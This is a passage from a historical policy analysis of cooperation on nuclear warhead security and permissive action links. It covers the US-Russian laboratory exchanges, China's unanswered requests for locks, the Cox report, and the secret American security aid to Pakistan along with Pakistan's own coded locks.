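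TOBOS, whose Russian initials stand for "technologies for ensuring the safety of dangerous systems", then took AMIS from the laboratory to Russian Ministry of Defense test sites near St Petersburg. Engineers tried out versions for storage buildings, trucks and trains. The project involved the 12th Main Directorate, the ministry branch that looks after Russia's warheads, and the Pentagon's Defense Threat Reduction Agency. Sviridov says that the Russian military later used some of the technology at its own facilities. The work was open enough for VNIIA to write a conference paper about such monitoring, *Russian technologies to provide security and monitoring of NW containers during transportation* (2005).

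TOBOS improved use control only slightly. It can alert a commander that someone is interfering with a stored warhead, so that guards arrive sooner, but unlike a PAL, it does not stop that person from arming the warhead. It also gives no protection once a crew has removed a warhead from its container and mounted it on a missile, which is when an unauthorized launch becomes possible.

### Did any lock change hands?

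The evidence against a transfer of locks is fairly strong. The twenty-two American and Russian participants who contributed to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies roundtable describe containers, solvents, alarms and canteen lunches, but none mentions a PAL. The agreement allowed only unclassified information and protection from outside the warhead, which ruled out a modern lock. Russia also had its own locks by then and little reason to want American ones.

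Participants in secret work can leave things out of their accounts. VNIIA's first list of more than 50 proposed topics included "safety components", and someone may have discussed locks in general terms under that heading. That would still have been expert advice, while supplying a lock would have needed a different legal basis.

Congress did change the law at about this time. On 5 October 1994, ten weeks before the two governments signed the exchange agreement, it added a new exception to the Atomic Energy Act. The text in the U.S. Code's *Access to Restricted Data* lets the President authorize the Energy Department to share Restricted Data for four purposes:

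- controlling and accounting for fissile and other weapons material;
- "the support of the control of and accounting for atomic weapons";
- verifying a treaty;
- setting international standards for classifying nuclear data.

The President must determine that sharing would promote the security of both countries and carry no unreasonable risk. Unlike the older exceptions for weapon data, this one does not require the recipient to contribute to American defense. The recipient also does not have to have made "substantial progress" on nuclear weapons or to want the data for building better ones. The text does not name a country, though Russia was the obvious candidate in 1994.

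This exception makes the Act less restrictive about helping rivals than its older provisions suggest, and it applies to China as much as to Russia. Whether the exception covers locks depends on the meaning of "control". Next to "accounting for", the word most naturally means custody, or knowing where the weapons are and who has them. A lawyer who favored sharing locks could argue that a device to prevent unauthorized use is control in the plainest sense. Even on that reading, the exception covers only information. The older rule on transferring weapon parts still applies to the lock itself, and the two governments would first need a formal agreement for cooperation under section 123 of the Act. Because the warhead exchange involved only unclassified information, it did not use the new exception.

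### Costs, results and complaints

Most of the money went on buildings and equipment. NNSA, the part of the Energy Department that runs the American weapon laboratories, reported spending about $1.6 billion on nuclear security in Russia since 1993, or roughly $115 million a year (NNSA 2007). It had improved security at about three quarters of the Russian warhead and material sites that worried the Americans, including all 50 of the navy's nuclear sites and 11 missile force sites. NNSA was also responsible for upgrades at nine warhead facilities under a joint statement Presidents Bush and Putin signed in Bratislava in 2005, and The Jerusalem Post later reported that eight were complete.

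Senator Lugar credited the wider Nunn–Lugar program with separating 6,564 warheads from their missiles by early 2005. That figure measures disarmament that Russia had already agreed to and that the aid helped it carry out. The effect on security is harder to measure because nobody knows how many thefts the fences prevented.

Critics argued that American aid let Russia spend its own money on other military projects. Supporters answered that the aid went to physical protection and did not improve the ability of Russian forces to operate. That doesn't meet the objection, because Russia could still spend the money it saved on protection on weapons. A better reply is that the aid freed very little money, because Russia would not have paid for much of this work itself in the 1990s, when its guards were leaving their posts to find firewood. This reply became weaker as Russia's finances recovered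 in the 2000s, and by then the United States should have been asking Russia to pay a larger share.

The critics could have objected more strongly to the scientific exchanges. One stated purpose of President Clinton's 1996 directive on them was to maintain the competence of the scientists responsible for confidence in both countries' stockpiles. Lev Ryabev, a deputy minister who oversaw the Russian side, acknowledges that joint work on computing and physics benefited the weapons programs, although it did not provide solutions that designers could apply to warheads. The United States was therefore helping a former enemy keep good weapon scientists, but it had reasons to do so. Both countries were giving up nuclear tests, and when Freedman asked Ryabev what worried him most about maintaining the stockpile, he answered, "People". He feared that scientists without test experience would miss the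 risks in small changes to a warhead.

The two sides also disagreed about what American visitors should be able to see. Congress wanted to know that a storehouse it had paid for held what Russia had promised to put there, while Russian officers did not want Americans looking inside. According to Paul White of Los Alamos, the plutonium store at Mayak worried both governments, and the dispute over checking its operations affected the warhead exchange. Hagengruber thinks Americans made matters worse because naive officials, profit-seeking companies and "nuclear tourism" hardened the Russian security service's attitude. These disputes slowed the work but did not stop it, as the number of sites NNSA secured shows.

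### How the work ended

The two governments renewed the exchange in 2000 and added dismantlement to its scope in a statement that White calls "deliberately ambiguous." Dozens of workshops and projects on transparency followed, but neither government ever used the results. After September 2001, the exchange also included more than 36 counterterrorism projects. Voznyuk says politicians told the Russian institutes in 2003 not to sign new contracts. The agreement expired in June 2005. Sandia had no new projects by 2006, and its staff finished the remaining work by 2009.

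Participants disagree about the reasons. Several Sandia engineers say the program lost its focus once it took on arms control and brought in laboratories that did not work on weapons. Vorontsova agrees but also cites the American request in 2006 for extra documents on liability and intellectual property, which took years to discuss. The original agreement had already barred lawsuits over damage from using shared information, but by 2006 the exchange involved contracts as well as advice. Both explanations are plausible, but the loss of focus probably did more damage, because transparency work took the engineers into the areas that Russian security officials most wanted to protect. Most participants also attribute the early success to personal trust, which was hard to extend to so many new people.

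Work on site security continued after the exchange ended, with NNSA supporting a training center for the Russian troops who guard and transport warheads. In June 2013, Russia declined to renew the agreement under which Nunn–Lugar had operated. According to an American statement reprinted in Scoop's *New Legal Framework for U.S.-Russian Nuclear Cooperation*, Russia would now take full responsibility for protecting its warheads. The replacement agreement was much narrower. Alexei Arbatov, a Russian arms control specialist, told The Moscow Times (*US and Russia Sign New Anti-Proliferation Deal*, 2013) that it was mostly about sharing safety and accounting expertise with third countries, though he had not seen the text.

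In September 2013 the two countries signed another agreement, on nuclear research, which might have revived contact between the laboratories. Russia annexed Crimea six months later, and the United States suspended much of its official nuclear contact with Russia. The joint program to secure nuclear materials ended on 16 December 2014, when Russia declined further assistance. By May 2015 the research agreement was also on hold, according to the Stanley Foundation's *Russia's Nuclear Security Policy* (2015).

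Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 made a revival even less likely. In *Working with the Adversary*, McDonnell (2023) judged the near-term prospects for American nuclear cooperation with Russia or China "very dim", though not permanently so. The last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals expired in February 2026. According to the Manila Bulletin's *Russia and US discussed nuclear arms and agreed talks need to start* (2026), the Kremlin said the two governments had discussed nuclear arms and agreed that talks should start soon. Those contacts were between diplomats and concerned limits on weapons. David Nokes of Sandia and White, who helped set up the exchange, have warned that the engineers who knew each other are retiring or dying, and that younger engineers have no comparable way to meet.

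## China's request for locks and the American refusal

China asked the United States for help with permissive action links (PALs), something Russia apparently never did, but received none. In the 1990s American laboratories instead advised Chinese institutes on guarding and tracking nuclear material, until an espionage scandal ended the contacts in 1999.

### The first request

Harold Agnew, who in 2007 called for helping every nuclear-armed state with locks, had earlier brought China's first known request for them to Washington. Siegfried Hecker, who directed Los Alamos from 1986 to 1997, describes this in *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* (2026). Agnew had left Los Alamos to run a nuclear technology company by the time Yang Fujia, a physicist at Fudan University in Shanghai, invited him to China. Agnew accepted on condition that he could see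 Lop Nur, the nuclear test site in the western region of Xinjiang. No Westerner had visited the site before.

Agnew made the trip in 1982 as a private citizen. He walked through the test tunnels and took rock samples home for Los Alamos to analyze. His hosts asked many questions about American weapons, and he later said he had told them very little. They also asked for help with PALs. When Agnew passed on the request, Energy Department officials replied that the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) did not allow such help.

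The treaty was a poor reason to refuse, because its ban on assistance does not cover help for China, which counted as a nuclear-weapon state even before it joined the treaty in 1992. The Atomic Energy Act barred the officials from sharing secrets about locks, but they could have given Chinese engineers the kind of general explanation that John McNaughton gave in Ann Arbor. Agnew may have misremembered their answer, since he told the story to the Nevada Test Site Oral History Project more than twenty years later.

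### Why China might have wanted locks

One explanation for China's request is that its leaders doubted the army's loyalty. In May 1989 a general who commanded one of the army's best units refused to lead it into Beijing against protesters. In 1967, during the Cultural Revolution, Wang Enmao, the military commander in Xinjiang, had reportedly threatened to seize the nuclear base there in a dispute with Mao's radical supporters. If the weapons had locks and Beijing kept the codes, a rebellious commander who captured a base would be unable to fire them.

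The 1989 protests can explain why Chinese interest in PALs lasted or grew, but not how it began, because Agnew's hosts had asked about them seven years earlier. The known requests came from weapon scientists, and no public evidence shows that the political leadership asked for locks or even knew that the scientists had.

Engelsberg Ideas' *Inside China's dangerous nuclear game* reports that American visitors in the 1990s concluded that neither safety nor weapon security was a high priority in China, and that the country relied on "politically reliable" guards. That arrangement works only while the guards are politically united. China's engineers may have worried about division among the guards more than their leaders did.

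Hecker and his colleagues reached a similar diagnosis in a May 1994 white paper for the Energy Department. They thought China had designed its warheads mainly for reliability and kept them safe through strict handling. The warheads apparently lacked one-point safety, meaning that high explosive going off at a single point, in a fire for instance, could set off a nuclear explosion. A PAL would not have prevented that. China needed better warhead designs at least as much as locks, and the United States was even less likely to help with warhead design.

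### What the laboratories exchanged

Yang invited the head of the Los Alamos weapons program to Lop Nur in 1989, but the protests delayed the trip until June 1990. Five Americans went, three of whom worked in intelligence. Their hosts knew this but still showed them secret sites.

One of the three, Danny Stillman, counted ten visits to China between 1990 and 2001, according to a news report that the Federation of American Scientists (2001) reproduced. Other accounts give nine trips, perhaps because they leave out the first. A former counterintelligence chief at Los Alamos said the officials who debriefed Stillman were very happy with what he was learning. Yanliang Pan writes in The Foreign Service Journal that the United States later used what the visitors learned about the depth and geology of the test tunnels to estimate the yields of Chinese weapons more precisely.

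In February 1994 Yang brought five visitors connected with the Chinese weapons program to Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia. They included General Qian Shaojun, a senior defense technology official, and Hu Side, who was about to take over the China Academy of Engineering Physics, which designs Chinese warheads. The group asked to see the Nevada test site in return for the American visit to Lop Nur, and the Energy Department refused.

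Hecker took four colleagues to the academy's headquarters in Mianyang that October. His hosts were particularly interested in collaborating on the built-in safety and security of weapons, the category that includes locks. Hecker recommended this to Washington as one of four subjects for cooperation, along with basic science, converting military research to civilian use, and nonproliferation.

The State Department had approved contacts in July but kept them to nonproliferation and the control of nuclear material. Officials from six government bodies supervised the American scientists. Workshops began in 1996 and joint projects in 1997. The Americans shared methods for:

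- physical protection, such as barriers and alarms;
- personnel reliability, which means checking that people with access to nuclear material can be trusted;
- material accounting, which means measuring and recording stocks so precisely that a theft shows up in the books.

The largest event was a week-long demonstration in June 1998 at a civilian institute in Beijing, where the two sides showed Chinese officials how these methods fit together. The program combined expert advice with some equipment, both for protecting material rather than warheads. In the Russian program, Sandia and a Russian laboratory tested alarms for warhead containers. Hecker complains that Los Alamos lost its close ties with the Chinese weapon scientists because of supervision and the arrival of civilian institutes.

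### Did Washington refuse, or never decide?

Accounts of the American response differ. Agnew remembered a plain refusal in the early 1980s. According to a newspaper report that Jeffrey Lewis quoted in 2007, the Clinton administration withheld PALs in the early 1990s because China might learn too much about American weapons from them. Other accounts describe repeated Chinese requests that the United States never answered.

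These versions are compatible if they describe different years. The Energy Department officials probably did say no to Agnew. In the 1990s, Hecker and his colleagues hoped to work up to weapon safety and security once less sensitive projects had built some trust, but the program ended before they did. No formal American decision on locks for China has become public. An official could oppose the idea for the reason in the newspaper report without putting it to the President, because doing nothing had the same effect as refusing.

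Officials also had political reasons to leave the letter unanswered. The United States had imposed sanctions on China after the killings in Beijing in June 1989, and many in Washington suspected China of helping the missile and nuclear programs of Pakistan and North Korea. In 1996 it emerged that a Chinese state company had sold Pakistan ring magnets, parts for uranium centrifuges. An official who proposed better locks for Chinese weapons that year would have had to defend the idea to reporters.

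Fear of giving away secrets was a good reason to withhold a modern lock, but it hardly applied to a general explanation or an early combination lock. Nothing on record suggests that US officials seriously considered offering either in the 1990s.

China might have declined even a generous American offer, or asked for the drawings without the hardware, because its scientists were dealing with a delegation full of intelligence analysts. Chinese officials also reportedly feared espionage and American-made devices.

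The engineers also lacked a shared technical vocabulary. The Chinese word *anquan*, like the Russian *bezopasnost*, can mean both safety and security. A proposal to cooperate on weapon *anquan* could refer to less sensitive explosives, a better fence or a coded lock, and American law treats these very differently. American and Chinese weapon designers had only a few visits to work out what each side meant, compared with more than a decade for American and Russian engineers.

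### The Cox report

In 1995 a Chinese informant walked into a CIA office in Taiwan with documents containing detailed information about the W88, an advanced American submarine missile warhead. In 1998 the House of Representatives set up a committee under Christopher Cox, a California Republican, to investigate the loss of satellite and missile technology to China. That October the committee extended its inquiry to the weapons laboratories.

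The committee concluded that China had stolen design information on the most advanced American warheads. It also said that Chinese penetration of the laboratories went back decades and "almost certainly continues today", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The China Problem*. Nextgov's *U.S.-China Nuclear Security Exchanges Hampered by Lingering Suspicions* (2014) reported that the committee alleged China was using the laboratory exchanges to collect classified weapon information. The Clinton administration acknowledged that the laboratories needed better security but said it had acted on the 1995 evidence, according to the Congressional Research Service's report *China*.

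The *New York Times* put the story on its front page in March 1999, and the government fired Wen Ho Lee, a Los Alamos scientist. Prosecutors never charged him with espionage. He spent months in solitary confinement and pleaded guilty to one count of mishandling secret information, and the judge apologized to him. The *Times* later conceded that its coverage had fallen short of its standards.

Scholars at Stanford University published a rebuttal in December 1999. They found that the committee had some important facts wrong and had drawn unwarranted conclusions. They also complained that readers could not tell how much China had learned from spies and how much from published sources.

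The findings of a panel under Admiral David Jeremiah, which had reviewed the intelligence agencies' damage assessment that spring, did not fully support either side. The panel agreed that China had obtained classified information by espionage, including at least basic design information on the W88, and that this had probably sped up Chinese work. But it thought China was more likely to have used the information to guide its own designs than to copy American ones. The panel also wanted a separate assessment of the laboratory contacts, because the contacts might be valuable for safety, nonproliferation, and command and control. The reference to command and control is the closest an official American body came in these years to endorsing help with Chinese use control.

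The formal exchange program cannot have been the source of the documents that the CIA received in 1995, the most serious charge against it, because its workshops began in 1996. The dates do not rule out the less formal visits that came before. The Wisconsin Project (2017), which tracks sensitive exports, cites a 1988 report in which congressional auditors found that unauthorized discussions of sensitive subjects had taken place during Chinese visits to the weapon laboratories. One was a visit by eleven Chinese nationals to Livermore to discuss fusion research that is also useful for thermonuclear weapons.

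American agencies and Congress strongly discouraged further contact after the report, but the Chinese government was the one that broke off relations with the laboratories.

### Who gained from the contacts?

Hecker argues that the exchanges were the right policy and that the United States lost more than China when they ended. Americans had seen inside a weapons program otherwise closed to them and had begun to discuss warhead safety with the people responsible for it. In his view, China built its arsenal mainly through its own work. It was more interested in how Americans ran a weapons laboratory than in the details of any particular weapon.

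Hecker is not a neutral witness, because he ran Los Alamos for most of the years in dispute, though he himself calls Lee's security violations egregious. He also seems to concede more than he intends to those who think that contact strengthened the Chinese weapons program. Knowing how to organize a weapons laboratory remains useful for decades, after a stolen drawing is out of date, and he reports that China rebuilt its weapons academy on American lines, with large experimental facilities, powerful computers and a graduate school of its own.

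The people who most distrusted the contacts give similar accounts. Stillman came to believe that China had built its nuclear technology "one graduate student at a time", by collecting papers, data and people from open science. Dan Stober, a reporter who covered the espionage cases, told PBS that Chinese hosts got information mostly by talking to visitors at length during tours and banquets. If they are right, most of what China gained came through universities, journals and conversation, and ending a supervised program on alarms and material accounting did little to stop those gains.

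Hecker's own visit provides the strongest evidence against taking Chinese talk of safety at face value. In October 1994 his hosts told him that they needed a few more nuclear tests to make their weapons safer, but they did not tell him that they were conducting one at Lop Nur that same week. Hui Zhang, a Harvard researcher, has since shown that this test demonstrated principles for a new generation of warheads, which later allowed China to put several on one missile. The safety work was also real, since a test in July 1996 demonstrated explosives that are much harder to set off by accident. But an American who helped with "safety" in 1994 could not have been sure whether he was helping to make weapons safer or to develop the new warheads.

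That is a good argument against joint work inside warheads, but a much weaker one against explaining locks in general terms. None of the losses in the published accounts involved the design of a PAL.

### Cooperation without the weapon laboratories

By 2004 relations had improved, and Hu Side told Hecker that he wanted to resume cooperation. General Qian's conditions were that the Energy Department state in writing that the earlier cooperation had been legal and had benefited both sides. Linton Brooks, who ran the American weapon laboratories, could get the Bush administration to agree to "legal" but not to "mutually beneficial".

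Qian would not give way. Hu explained that much of the Chinese public had believed the Cox report, so even the friends and relatives of scientists who had been national heroes thought the scientists had stolen their results. The Obama administration did not provide the letter either.

Cooperation continued through civilian institutes. Before the 2008 Beijing Olympics, China and the United States improved protection at 11 facilities that held radioactive sources. They then jointly paid for a nuclear security training center outside Beijing, which opened in March 2016. Hecker believes that methods from this civilian work spread to the weapons complex and greatly improved security there. It is safer to rely on his statement elsewhere in the same account that nobody is sure how much the complex adopted, because the Americans had lost their direct contacts.

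*Technical Cooperation on Nuclear Risk Reduction with China* (Brandt and Hecker, 2023) describes a Stanford University program that resumed talks with Chinese weapon analysts between 2014 and 2020. The talks covered smuggling, radioactive "dirty bombs" and North Korea. To avoid handing over technology, the participants worked on defining threats and deciding what a security system has to do. The organizers reasoned that China could by then build whatever equipment it wanted. The same approach would suit locks, but the program did not cover them, and it stopped when the pandemic began.

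Official relations had worsened by then. In 2018 the United States heavily restricted civil nuclear exports to China, citing theft and possible military use. The remaining contact is mostly unofficial. On 28 and 29 July 2026, Chinese and American experts met at the training center to discuss new reactors, attacks on nuclear facilities and the use of artificial intelligence in nuclear security. NTI, the American nonprofit that helped organize the meeting, says rivalry has "derailed" official engagement on the subject (NTI 2026).

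### Do Chinese warheads have locks now?

Nobody outside the Chinese government and perhaps a few others seems to know whether China has since obtained locks. Hecker's white paper suggested that Russia might already have helped China with PALs by 1994. Russian and Chinese weapon institutes began working together in 1992 and were still doing so in 2020, according to a letter from the head of the Chinese academy. But Hecker reviewed published Russian sources and found much joint science and very little on security or safety, so the suggestion remains a guess. China could also have developed locks alone, since its engineers had known what they wanted since at least 1982 and can test a lock without a nuclear explosion.

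For a long time, the American refusal mattered less than it would have elsewhere, because China had a small arsenal, a no-first-use policy, and warheads kept in central storage, separate from their delivery systems. The readiness effect gave the best reason to withhold locks from this kind of force.

China is changing its nuclear posture without any American locks. Hecker puts its arsenal at perhaps 600 warheads, and the American government expects more than 1,000 by 2030. Mount (2024) notes that China may still store the warheads for its mobile missiles centrally, but the United States believes it will probably prepare many of its new silo and submarine weapons to launch on warning of an attack. A submarine on patrol with such weapons carries warheads already mounted on its missiles, so central storage no longer protects them from unauthorized use. The remaining safeguards are the crew's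 discipline, a two-person rule if China applies one, and any locks on the missiles or warheads.

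## Pakistan: what was asked for, refused and given

US officials debated at least twice whether to give Pakistan permissive action links (PALs), after its nuclear tests in 1998 and after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and decided against it both times. After 2001 the United States secretly spent almost $100 million on training and equipment to help Pakistan guard its weapons and nuclear material. Pakistan says it has built its own coded locks, but no outsider seems to have examined them.

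### From the tests to the coup

India tested nuclear weapons in May 1998, and Pakistan followed about two weeks later. The Clinton administration still hoped that Pakistan would give up its weapons, and an offer to make them safer to keep would have undercut that hope. The administration also worried about setting an example for other countries. According to the Congressional Research Service, Strobe Talbott, the deputy secretary of state, wrote a few months later that the United States could not concede "even by implication" that India and Pakistan had become nuclear-weapon states. He feared that others might then try to gain the same status by testing.

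Pakistan's arsenal looked more dangerous in 1999. Former Clinton officials say that the Pakistani military began preparing nuclear missiles while Pakistani and Indian troops were fighting in the Kargil mountains. In October General Pervez Musharraf seized power in a coup. Lewis recalls that a friend of his published an article that year arguing that the coup showed why the United States should declassify basic information about PALs. This was a modest proposal, since Pakistani and Indian engineers could have read the material without letting an American near a warhead.

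Pakistanis also reportedly asked for help with locks early on, though little about their requests is public. Feroz Khan, a retired brigadier who served in the Strategic Plans Division, the military body that runs the arsenal, says the Americans wanted design details while Pakistan wanted only the concept.

Both positions make sense. An American engineer can't fit a lock inside a warhead without learning how the warhead is wired, and American intelligence agencies would have liked to have that information. A Pakistani engineer who had helped build the warhead already knew the wiring, but needed to learn what a good lock has to do and which mistakes the Americans had made. If Khan is right, the United States could have met the request with conversations like those at Dubrovnik in 1963.

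Unofficial dialogues did take place, but in those on public record the Pakistanis did much of the explaining. In January 2002, during a military standoff with India, Italian scientists from the Pugwash movement met General Khalid Kidwai, who headed the Strategic Plans Division. *A Quarter Century of Nuclear South Asia* (Yusuf and Zeb, 2026) recounts that Kidwai told them in broad terms what might lead Pakistan to use nuclear weapons, such as the loss of much of its territory or armed forces. An Italian group returned in 2008 and asked about security. Kidwai used such meetings to persuade foreigners that Pakistan controlled its weapons, much as McNaughton's Ann Arbor speech may have been meant to reassure Moscow about American weapons.

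### What the lawyers decided

*U.S. Secretly Aids Pakistan in Guarding Nuclear Arms* (Sanger and Broad, New York Times, 2007) is the most detailed public account of the later debate and the aid that followed. In September 2001 the United States was preparing to invade Afghanistan, and many officials feared that the Taliban would go looking for Pakistan's weapons. Shortly before Secretary of State Colin Powell flew to Islamabad, the administration began to debate what it could offer. Many of the government's nuclear experts wanted to offer PALs because they thought Pakistan's arsenal was among the most vulnerable in the world to terrorists. But officials at the State Department and elsewhere ruled that the transfer would violate the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) and American law.

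Sanger and Broad report that the legal analysis found any help to Pakistan's nuclear weapons program illegal, including protective gear as well as locks. The United States then supplied protective gear for six years, so the strictest reading did not prevail. Congress did not share that reading either. A law for fiscal year 2003 made it American policy to encourage India and Pakistan to protect their nuclear devices. Congress added that talks on the subject would not amount to recognizing either country as a nuclear-weapon state.

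In practice, the administration was willing to help with fences but not with a lock inside the warhead. This fits the Congressional Research Service's view that help is legally riskier the more closely it is tied to a nuclear weapons program. However, *Pakistan's Nuclear Weapons* (Kerr and Nikitin 2010) notes reports that the United States shared best practices and technical measures for preventing unauthorized or accidental use. If those reports are accurate, American experts were advising Pakistan on use control itself while their government withheld the best-known device for it.

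Lewis (2010), in *Managing the Danger from Pakistan's Nuclear Stockpile*, doubts that the law was decisive. He points out that determined administrations have found ways around such restrictions, as Nixon's did when it helped France, which had not signed the NPT at the time. This precedent suggests that an administration could get around the Atomic Energy Act, but it is much weaker evidence that one could get around the NPT. The treaty's ban on assistance, whatever exactly it forbids, covers help for Pakistan but did not cover help for France, which had exploded a bomb before 1967.

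### Secrets, readiness and a second device

Some officials also feared that a PAL would teach Pakistan too much about American weapons. They had more reason to worry after early 2004. Abdul Qadeer Khan, the metallurgist who had led Pakistan's uranium enrichment program, had sold nuclear technology to Iran, North Korea and Libya, and Libya had received a bomb design. An American lock design could have been sold through the same kind of network. A buyer who copied the lock would have done little harm, since the copy would have made its weapons safer, but one who studied it for weak points might have learned something about getting past American locks.

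The objection that use controls could make a state more willing to keep its weapons ready was stronger for Pakistan than for most countries. According to the 2016 update of the Congressional Research Service's *Pakistan’s Nuclear Weapons*, Samar Mubarakmand, a leading Pakistani weapon scientist, has said that Pakistan keeps each weapon "in three to four different parts at three to four different locations". A thief would have to rob several guarded sites to get a working bomb. American policy after the tests was to keep India and Pakistan from deploying their weapons, and a device that made Pakistani generals more comfortable keeping weapons assembled would have worked against that policy.

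Some people doubt that the parts are kept so far apart. Kidwai told his Italian visitors in 2008 that the weapons would be ready at the shortest notice, and according to an account of the visit, some warheads may even have been attached to their missiles. Storing the parts separately also gives insiders more chances to steal nuclear material, because it requires more sites.

Washington also debated environmental sensing devices, which let a weapon arm only after it senses a real flight or drop. In some ways these would have suited Pakistan better than locks. They have no code to lose or leak, and a group that stole a warhead without its missile would have trouble setting it off. But they would not protect against a missile crew that fired without orders, because the missile would fly normally and the warhead would arm. They also have to go inside the warhead, so they raise the same legal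 and secrecy problems as locks.

### The fear of a kill switch

Pakistani officials suspected that any American device in their warheads might contain a hidden "kill switch" that would let the United States turn the weapons off. No evidence has emerged that Washington planned this. The suspicion was still reasonable, because a lock is designed to stop the weapon from working, which makes it an unusually good place to hide a kill switch. A dishonest supplier would only need to make the lock reject the correct code after a certain date or some rare signal. Pakistani engineers could test a sample thousands of times without encountering the trigger.

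They also had reason to think that the United States might want such a switch. In the autumn of 2001, Pakistan's leaders were unsure whether the United States would attack their nuclear sites if Pakistan refused to help against the Taliban. Musharraf reportedly moved the arsenal to at least six secret locations. In 2005 a senator asked Condoleezza Rice, the incoming secretary of state, what would happen to the weapons if radical Islamists took power. She replied that the United States had noted the problem and was "prepared to try to deal with it". The American ambassador said in 2009 that the United States did not intend to seize Pakistani weapons, but Pakistani planners could hardly rely on that.

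Even an offer of help could look like an attempt to take control. According to a Pakistani news report in February 2003, the Bush administration had asked Pakistan to install American command and control for its nuclear weapons. The report may well have been wrong, but once the public saw locks as a form of American control, any Pakistani government would have found them hard to accept.

The kill-switch fear applies only to hardware. Pakistan could have built a lock itself from a general description, using no American parts. Lewis suspects that Pakistani officials were at least as worried about the secrets they would have to reveal. When American officials gave France negative guidance, French experts first had to describe their own designs. Pakistan would have had to send its weapon designers to similar meetings, and it was probably unwilling to let Americans meet them.

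### What the secret program paid for

The Energy and State Departments designed the aid program, modeling it largely on their work in Russia. By late 2007 it had cost slightly less than $100 million over six years, about 1 percent of known American aid to Pakistan in that period. That averaged about $17 million a year, compared with roughly $115 million a year for nuclear security in Russia, which had a far larger arsenal.

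| Help | What it was for | What is known about its use |
|---|---|---|
| Fences, surveillance systems, intrusion detectors, identification systems | Keeping intruders out of nuclear sites | The Strategic Plans Division received the equipment; the Americans did not know which sites it went to |
| Radiation detectors and tracking equipment | Noticing when nuclear material leaves a secure area | Pakistan says the tracing equipment was for ports and other exit points |
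| Helicopters and night-vision goggles | Patrols and responding to an attack | The United States also supplied these openly, so they may not all belong in the $100 million |
| Training in the United States | Site security and material accounting | Sandia did most of it and had trained about 200 Pakistanis by 2010, who trained others at home |
| Advice on vetting staff | Finding unreliable people before they get access | Pakistan set up a personnel reliability program similar to the American one |
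| A training center in Pakistan | Training guards locally | Due to open in 2007; still not operating in late 2010 |

These figures come mainly from Sanger and Broad and from Lewis. The Washington Post had reported on some of the equipment a week before the Times did. Foreign Policy In Focus' *How Not to Handle Nuclear Security* quotes the Post's passage, which mentioned detectors and identification systems worth "tens of millions of dollars". None of the items went inside a warhead.

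The Times had known about the program for more than three years but held the story because the Bush administration argued that publication could hurt the effort to secure the weapons. CJR's *The Times’s Three-Year Silence on Pakistan’s Nukes* (2007) questioned that decision. By November 2007 Kidwai had publicly acknowledged "international" help, Pakistani media had discussed parts of the program, and Musharraf's hold on power was weakening. The newspaper told the White House it was reopening the matter, and the White House withdrew its request to hold the story.

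Pakistan's Foreign Office called the story distorted and exaggerated. Its statement, reported in Dawn's *N-weapons security report distorted* (2007), did not deny the cooperation but described it as "rudimentary training and ideas" plus some basic equipment. Pakistan's government had good reason to play down the aid to its own public, while American officials had reason to make it sound substantial. Both descriptions fit the list in the table.

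### What the Americans could check

American officials had no direct access to Pakistan's nuclear sites or the people who worked there, whereas in Russia they visited sites to find weak points and complained when Russian officers kept them out of particular buildings. Air Commodore Khalid Banuri of Pakistan's Strategic Plans Division called direct access a red line. Another Pakistani official said in 2009 that the country would "pick and choose" among security measures and accept only non-intrusive ones.

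Pakistan had a military reason for this. It protects its weapons from an Indian first strike by keeping their locations secret. The best way to guard nuclear weapons against thieves is to keep them in a few well-protected places, but that also makes them easier for an enemy to destroy, because there are fewer places to bomb. Russia, by contrast, had so many weapons that it could show Americans some storage sites without risking its ability to retaliate.

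The United States could therefore judge what trainees had learned much better than what its money had achieved. Sandia's instructors could see whether a trainee understood how to test an alarm, but not whether anyone had installed the alarm or was watching the screen. "You are never sure what you really accomplished," one former official told Sanger and Broad. Rolf Mowatt-Larssen, a former head of intelligence at the Energy Department, said in 2009 that there was little transparency about how Pakistan spent the money, but he still thought it well spent.

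The many American statements of confidence in Pakistan's nuclear security are therefore weaker evidence than they seem. Two American intelligence assessments in November 2007 concluded that the arsenal was safe under current conditions, but officials said they were taking Pakistani assurances at face value. Admiral Michael Mullen, the top American military officer, said in 2008 that the weapons were secure as far as he could tell, but that they were not his weapons and there were limits to what he knew. India's national security adviser also said he thought the arsenal was safe. His opinion is somewhat more persuasive because an Indian official gained little by flattering Pakistan, though he had no better access.

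### Pakistan's own locks

Kidwai and other Pakistani officials have said since the early 2000s that their weapons have the "functional equivalent" of PALs. In 2008 Kidwai argued that a country able to build nuclear weapons and cruise missiles could surely build a lock, which is far simpler. Mubarakmand gave some details of the codes in a 2004 television interview. Some press reports say the United States supplied PALs in 2003, but former Pakistani officers say Pakistan developed its own. Sanger and Broad's account of the American refusal is more detailed and fits everything else known about the program.

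Kidwai is right that Pakistan could have built a lock. The first American ones were simple electromechanical switches with a four-digit code, and Pakistan's engineers had far better electronics to work with. Whether they built a good one is harder to say, because Pakistani statements mix up several things:

- Current and former officials say that at least two people, and perhaps three, must authenticate a launch code. This may only confirm that an order is genuine, in which case a crew could still physically fire the weapon without one.
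- Published descriptions mention coded devices that Pakistan installs when it makes the weapons, with codes that authorities issue shortly before use. A weapon with such a device won't arm until someone enters the code.
- A modern American PAL also resists anyone who tries to bypass it. No public evidence shows that Pakistan's locks do this.

Lewis concludes that the Pakistani devices are probably "not PALS at all". He thinks they let a pilot or missile crew arm the weapon with a code from the cockpit or launcher, and that someone with the weapon and some skill could bypass them. He also warns that one code usually covers a large group of weapons, so a single leaked code could unlock many of them. He thinks Pakistani officials may use "PAL" loosely to include sensing devices and other safety features.

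His technical warnings are sound, but his conclusion depends on a strict definition of a PAL. American crews could also operate the early Category B switches from the cockpit, and those switches had little protection against tampering. If they count as PALs, Pakistan may well have PALs too, roughly like those the United States had in the 1960s. Such devices would stop an impulsive officer more reliably than thieves with a workshop and a few weeks to bypass them.

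Outsiders can't settle this from public sources. Pakistan could let a foreign expert try to defeat a lock mounted on a dummy warhead, which would reveal little about a real warhead. But this would give a foreigner practice at defeating Pakistan's locks, and as far as is known, Pakistan has not agreed to any such test.

### India's silence

American officials who considered helping Pakistan usually considered India too. India reportedly showed little interest. Pakistani officials often talked about the safety of their weapons, but the Congressional Research Service noted in 2005 that India had said nothing on the subject. India had also turned down technical cooperation with the International Atomic Energy Agency, except on a regional basis, because it did not want to appear to need help. But it was willing to discuss civilian reactors, and Indian experts attended a Sandia course on physical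 protection in 2002.

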